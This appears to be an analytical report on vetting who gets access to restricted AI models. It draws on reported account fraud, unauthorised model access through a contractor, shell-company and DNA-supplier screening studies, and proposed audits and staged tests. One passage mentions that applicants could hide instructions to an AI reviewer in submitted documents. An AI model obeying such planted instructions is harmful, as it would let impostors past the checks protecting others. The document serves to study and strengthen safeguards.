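In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model, an average of fewer than 700 each, so any single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic saw the pattern when it compared accounts.

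The case shows that a determined organisation will create thousands of identities when each one costs almost nothing. It doesn't show how well Anthropic's vetting programmes work, because those were ordinary accounts. Asking for a photo ID and a live selfie makes each identity much more expensive. That is a good defence against someone who needs 24,000 accounts, but a weaker one against someone who needs one account with permission to write exploits.

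In April, a group used Mythos Preview without authorisation. One member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026), and the group combined that person's access with information leaked from another company. It had used the model continuously since the release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later.

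Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

No one has reported wrongdoing by any of the roughly 50 organisations Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing. The weak point was a company working for Anthropic, so developers need to vet their suppliers as carefully as their customers. The slow discovery is also worrying. Anthropic's statement suggests that it was responding to the journalists, although it may have known more than it said. The group's restraint was luck, because no safeguard had selected for it.

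Meta's LLaMA is the standard example of access being passed on. In February 2023, Meta offered the model's weights to researchers, reviewing each application individually. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online, where anyone could copy them. After that, refusing an applicant did very little to keep the weights from them.

Vetting protects weights poorly because a single failure is enough to leak them. If 1,000 approved researchers each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the files, the chance that none of them does is less than 1%. When the developer hosts the model, the same kind of failure might let in one outsider until somebody closes the account. The Mythos group got that kind of access, which Anthropic could end.

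### An example with invented figures

Suppose 10,000 institutions apply for access and ten are hostile. The developer's check catches 90% of the hostile applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. These figures are invented.

| | Hostile | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Approved | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |

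Fewer than 2% of the refused applicants are hostile, because honest applicants outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one and even a small error rate produces hundreds of wrongful refusals. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent. A developer that shares its refusals with competitors or a government should also share the reasons, since otherwise about 500 honest institutions could come under suspicion wherever the refusals are shared.

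Suppose that 1% of the approved institutions suffer a stolen login or a disloyal employee each year. That is about 95 cases, compared with one hostile applicant who passed the check. Improving the check to catch 99% of hostile applicants would keep out 0.9 more of them on average, while halving the rate of compromise would prevent about 47 cases a year.

This result doesn't depend much on the number of hostile applicants. If there were 100 instead of ten, ten would get in, and about 94 institutions would still be compromised. The result depends much more on the 1% compromise rate. With ten hostile applicants, compromises would be as rare as approved hostile applicants only if about one approved institution in 9,500 were compromised each year.

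The two cases may not be equally harmful, though. Someone who invents a company to get a restricted model has a plan for it, while a thief who steals a batch of passwords may never notice that one of them gives access to the model. The false applicant would therefore have a higher chance of harmful use in the harm formula used earlier. One false applicant would have to do about 95 times as much damage as the average compromise to matter as much in the first year. A biological weapon could do that much damage, so strict entry checks still make sense at the highest tiers. For a tier that mostly covers analysing malicious software, the developer would probably prevent more harm by spending the money on login security and monitoring.

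The example also helps to assess Anthropic's rule that refused applicants may try again after seven days. If each review were independent of the last, a second try would reduce the number of honest institutions without access from about 500 to 25 and raise the number of hostile ones admitted from one to about two. A single retry therefore seems worthwhile, but after ten tries six or seven of the ten hostile applicants would have been admitted.

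In practice, the results of repeated reviews are correlated. An honest firm with no certificates will fail next week for the same reason it failed this week, so retries help it less than they would if each review were independent. Retries also help a hostile applicant less if the reviewer compares each new application with the last.

### The experiment on shell companies

No one has published real error rates for AI vetting, but researchers have measured them in other fields. The largest body of evidence concerns shell companies, which have a legal identity but no real business. Criminals use them to hide who owns money. International rules require that authorities be able to find the real owner, so in practice the agents who set up these companies have to ask customers for identity documents.

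In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do ask. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, valued confidentiality, and asked about the price. In nearly all of the emails, the consultant also asked which documents the agent would need.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the customer came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, the customer came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, the customer came from a country that the researchers associated with terrorist financing and claimed to work in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules, warned of penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

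In 48% of replies, the agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. The researchers also calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered to set up a company without any identity documents. A higher number means better compliance.

| Type of customer or agent | Approaches needed |
|---|---|
| Baseline customer | 11.5 |
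| Customer with signs of corruption | 11.3 |
| Customer with signs of terrorist financing | 18.5 |
| Agents in rich countries | 7.8 |
| Agents in developing countries | 12 |
| Agents in tax havens | 25.2 |

The agents were supposed to look harder at riskier customers. They were somewhat more careful about terrorism, but signs of corruption made almost no difference to whether a customer could get an untraceable company. Telling agents about the rules didn't help much. When the customer offered to pay extra, the share of approaches that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%.

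About half of the agents outside the main American sample never answered, but most of this silence had nothing to do with screening out suspicious customers. When the researchers sent a harmless message asking whether the firm was still in business, 91% of the international agents that had ignored every earlier email ignored this one too.

A decade of new rules brought no clear improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the decline may not be real. The same team also tested banks. ICIJ (2021), a network of investigative journalists, reported that the banks also kept accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial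 crime.

### What carries over from shell companies to AI

An AI developer has advantages that a company-formation agent lacks. The agent sells a cheap product to a stranger and has little involvement afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI keep control of the model, can watch how customers use it, and would suffer badly if an approved customer caused a disaster. So few developers offer the strongest models that an applicant also can't try a dozen of them until one is careless. That advantage will shrink as more companies match those models, and as developers let more partners and outside platforms provide access.

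The indifference to warning signs is more likely to recur in vetting for AI access. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence depends on the type of organisation, so two testing firms with the same accreditation can submit the same proof even if one has a much stranger owner. Anthropic's reviewers may ask the second firm for more, but the experiment is a reason to check that they do. David Lewis, then executive secretary of the body that sets the anti-money-laundering rules, complained in 2019 that banks' checks too often become "a tick-box process".

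Written rules are also a poor guide to what reviewers do. Findley and colleagues compared each jurisdiction's laws with its agents' behaviour in the first experiment. Agents in places with stricter laws behaved better, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Most of what outsiders know about AI vetting comes from developers' published rules, which may be an equally poor guide to individual decisions.

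Unverified statements are weaker still. British law requires companies to declare their real owners on a public register, but at the time of the 2022 paper they didn't have to provide proof. One entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A customer's statement that it has a security control is similarly weak evidence if nobody checks it.

In the first experiment, agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered a company without documents, and several countries that regulate agents had near-perfect records. Agents in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones, so good checking doesn't seem to require much money. Findley and colleagues recommend licensing agents, requiring them to collect identification, and auditing whether they do. For AI, this supports having outside auditors, which the companies have promised, compare a sample of vetting decisions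 with the evidence in the files.

### Customer checks at DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer comparison for the biology programmes. Many of their customers are the kind of scientist who might apply for GPT-Rosalind, and these customers offer similar proof, such as publications and a biosafety officer's approval.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately people and AI models check customers who order synthetic nucleic acids. The researchers prepared 41 profiles based on real researchers, each with a simulated order for a sensitive sequence. Two human experts and five AI models, each with two sets of tools, then checked facts such as whether the customer worked at the institution and whether the customer or the institution appeared on a sanctions list.

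The two human experts reached the right answer 89.0% of the time and the best AI set-up 90.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 41 profiles. The AI cost $1.18 per customer, including a human review of its report, compared with $14.04 for a person working alone. Both experts co-wrote the paper and work on screening tools, but they had no training for the task, so a supplier's own staff might do better or worse.

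The 89% accuracy score covers four separate checks on each customer. If the errors were independent, about 63% of customers would get four correct results. One wrong result needn't lead to a wrong decision, since a person still weighs the whole file, but reviewers should expect mistakes in a large share of files.

The bigger limitation is that none of the 41 customers was trying to deceive anyone. In a separate trial with one fabricated customer, eight of the ten AI set-ups wrongly cleared the customer's institution, even though all ten had spotted most of the other warning signs. One customer is too few to give an error rate, but the trial suggests that a developer can't use results on honest applicants to estimate how many impostors it would catch. Acelas and colleagues also warn that an applicant could hide instructions to the AI in submitted documents. They want AI to gather the information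 and a human to make the decision, which seems right for AI developers too.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a larger test of DNA suppliers, in which Edison, Toner and Esvelt found in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill test orders that could have contributed to a dangerous pathogen. Twelve of the companies belonged to the industry's main screening body. That body replied that the test was misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened the customers correctly.

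Both sides may be partly right. Filling a trusted customer's order isn't necessarily a failure of vetting, so the figure of 36 out of 38 doesn't show how many strangers would have succeeded. But if a famous laboratory's name is enough to get a sensitive order through, impersonators have a strong reason to use it. The problem is worse for AI developers, because a DNA supplier can look again at each order, while an AI developer approves an institution once and then answers thousands of requests that nobody has seen in advance.

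### Honest applicants who look suspicious

A check that wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate applicants refuses some groups more often than others. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, describe who tends to have trouble. Suppliers told them that in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, scientists at respected universities commonly use private email accounts. Innocent people also share names with people on government watchlists, and converting names from another script adds to the confusion.

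Requiring a biosafety officer's signature can exclude good scientists, even though it is one of the better proofs a biology applicant can offer. An early draft of a standard order form asked every established life-science institution for this kind of formal approval. The drafters learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones with funding from the Institut Pasteur, have no such process. They added other routes, such as showing that the institution is a legal entity and provides biosafety training. An AI developer could also accept alternatives, and should check its refusals by country before assuming that its list of accepted proofs is neutral.

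Some honest applicants also make vetting harder for themselves by giving too little detail. Suppliers reported that customers asked what a sensitive order is for often write only "research purposes". A reviewer who refuses them without asking for more detail will turn away many people who were just in a hurry.

Anthropic warns members of its Cyber Verification Program that its safeguards may still block work their tier allows. A full count of wrongly refused work would therefore include blocked requests from approved customers as well as rejected applications.

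### What the developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have said more about how many institutions they admit than about anything else.

| Figure | Public information by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approvals | OpenAI: 2,000 organisations and workspaces in Daybreak by September. Anthropic: about 200 Glasswing members in June, but no total in the rules of its Cyber Verification Program |
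| Refusals | No figure in either company's programme rules |
| Suspensions and removals | No figure in either company's programme rules |
| Confirmed misuse by vetted customers | No figure in either company's programme rules |
| Time to a decision | Anthropic gives targets and admits that Red Team reviews are late, but gives no actual times |

The approval figures mean little without the number of applicants. OpenAI might have approved 2,000 of 2,100 applicants or 2,000 of 50,000, and the second programme would be far more selective. Both companies sometimes describe accounts they have banned, but a few examples aren't enough to calculate a rate.

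A removal count alone would be hard to interpret. If Anthropic reported that it had removed no customers in a year, its vetting might be excellent or its monitoring might be poor. Customers with zero data retention add to this uncertainty, because misuse is harder to detect when the company doesn't keep their prompts and outputs. Each company should report how many approved customers it can monitor, and give the misuse figures for that group separately.

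Secrecy has some justification at the highest tier, where reporting even a handful of removals could identify the institutions involved. It is much harder to justify for a programme with thousands of members, because an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that a developer refused 8% of applicants last year. Hurel and colleagues recommend incident reporting and regular reviews of outside access, which would also let developers learn from each other's mistakes.

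### Tests that would show whether vetting works

NIST, the US standards agency, supports a monthly exercise that tests how well DNA suppliers screen sequences. Suppliers label 1,000 sequences, including 200 that they should flag and 200 harmless ones. As of July 2026, the median supplier caught 96.75% of the sequences it should have flagged. The exercise doesn't cover customer screening, but a similar set of applicant files with known answers would let AI developers compare their reviewers.

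To pass NIST's test, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and get more than 75% of its answers right overall. If the overall score covers only the 400 sequences with known answers, a supplier could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones and still pass. A vetting programme with that pass mark could turn away thousands of honest applicants. Acelas and colleagues argue that standards should set acceptable rates for both missed threats and false alarms.

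Files with known answers don't test the whole process, because a real impostor can also answer follow-up questions. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the nonprofit Engineering Biology Research Consortium, describes a fuller test for DNA suppliers. The plan is to send suppliers orders from different kinds of customers through the normal ordering system, and to report the results without naming the suppliers.

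A developer could test its own programme in the same way, by having a separate team submit fake applications without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers refused 60 hostile applications in a row, the developer could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of similar ones would get through. It would need about 300 refusals in a row to show that the figure was below 1%. The team should also submit pairs of applications that differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's country or owner, to see whether reviewers respond to real warning signs or to nationality.

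Such tests have legal limits. The shell-company researchers never bought a company, because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. An AI developer can authorise a test of its own staff but not the forging of a passport, so testing the identity check would require a government's help.

The developer could measure wrongful refusals by giving a random sample of 100 refused applications to new reviewers who don't know the first decision. If the new reviewers approve 60, the original reviewers are probably too strict or the rules are too vague. Mixing in some approved applications would keep the new reviewers from guessing that every file was a refusal.

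The developer also needs to know how quickly it would notice a compromised partner, which in the invented example is far more common than a false applicant. With an institution's consent, a tester could borrow one of its logins and make harmless requests that look suspicious, and the developer could measure how long it takes anyone to react. The test should include customers whose records the developer doesn't hold, since their own staff may be the only people who could notice.

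Staged break-ins would also make the real misuse figures more informative. Suppose a developer stages 20 break-ins and its monitors catch eight, or 40%. If the monitors also find four real cases that year, the true number is probably nearer ten. This estimate is rough, because real thieves may hide better than testers do, but it is much more useful than the count of four alone.
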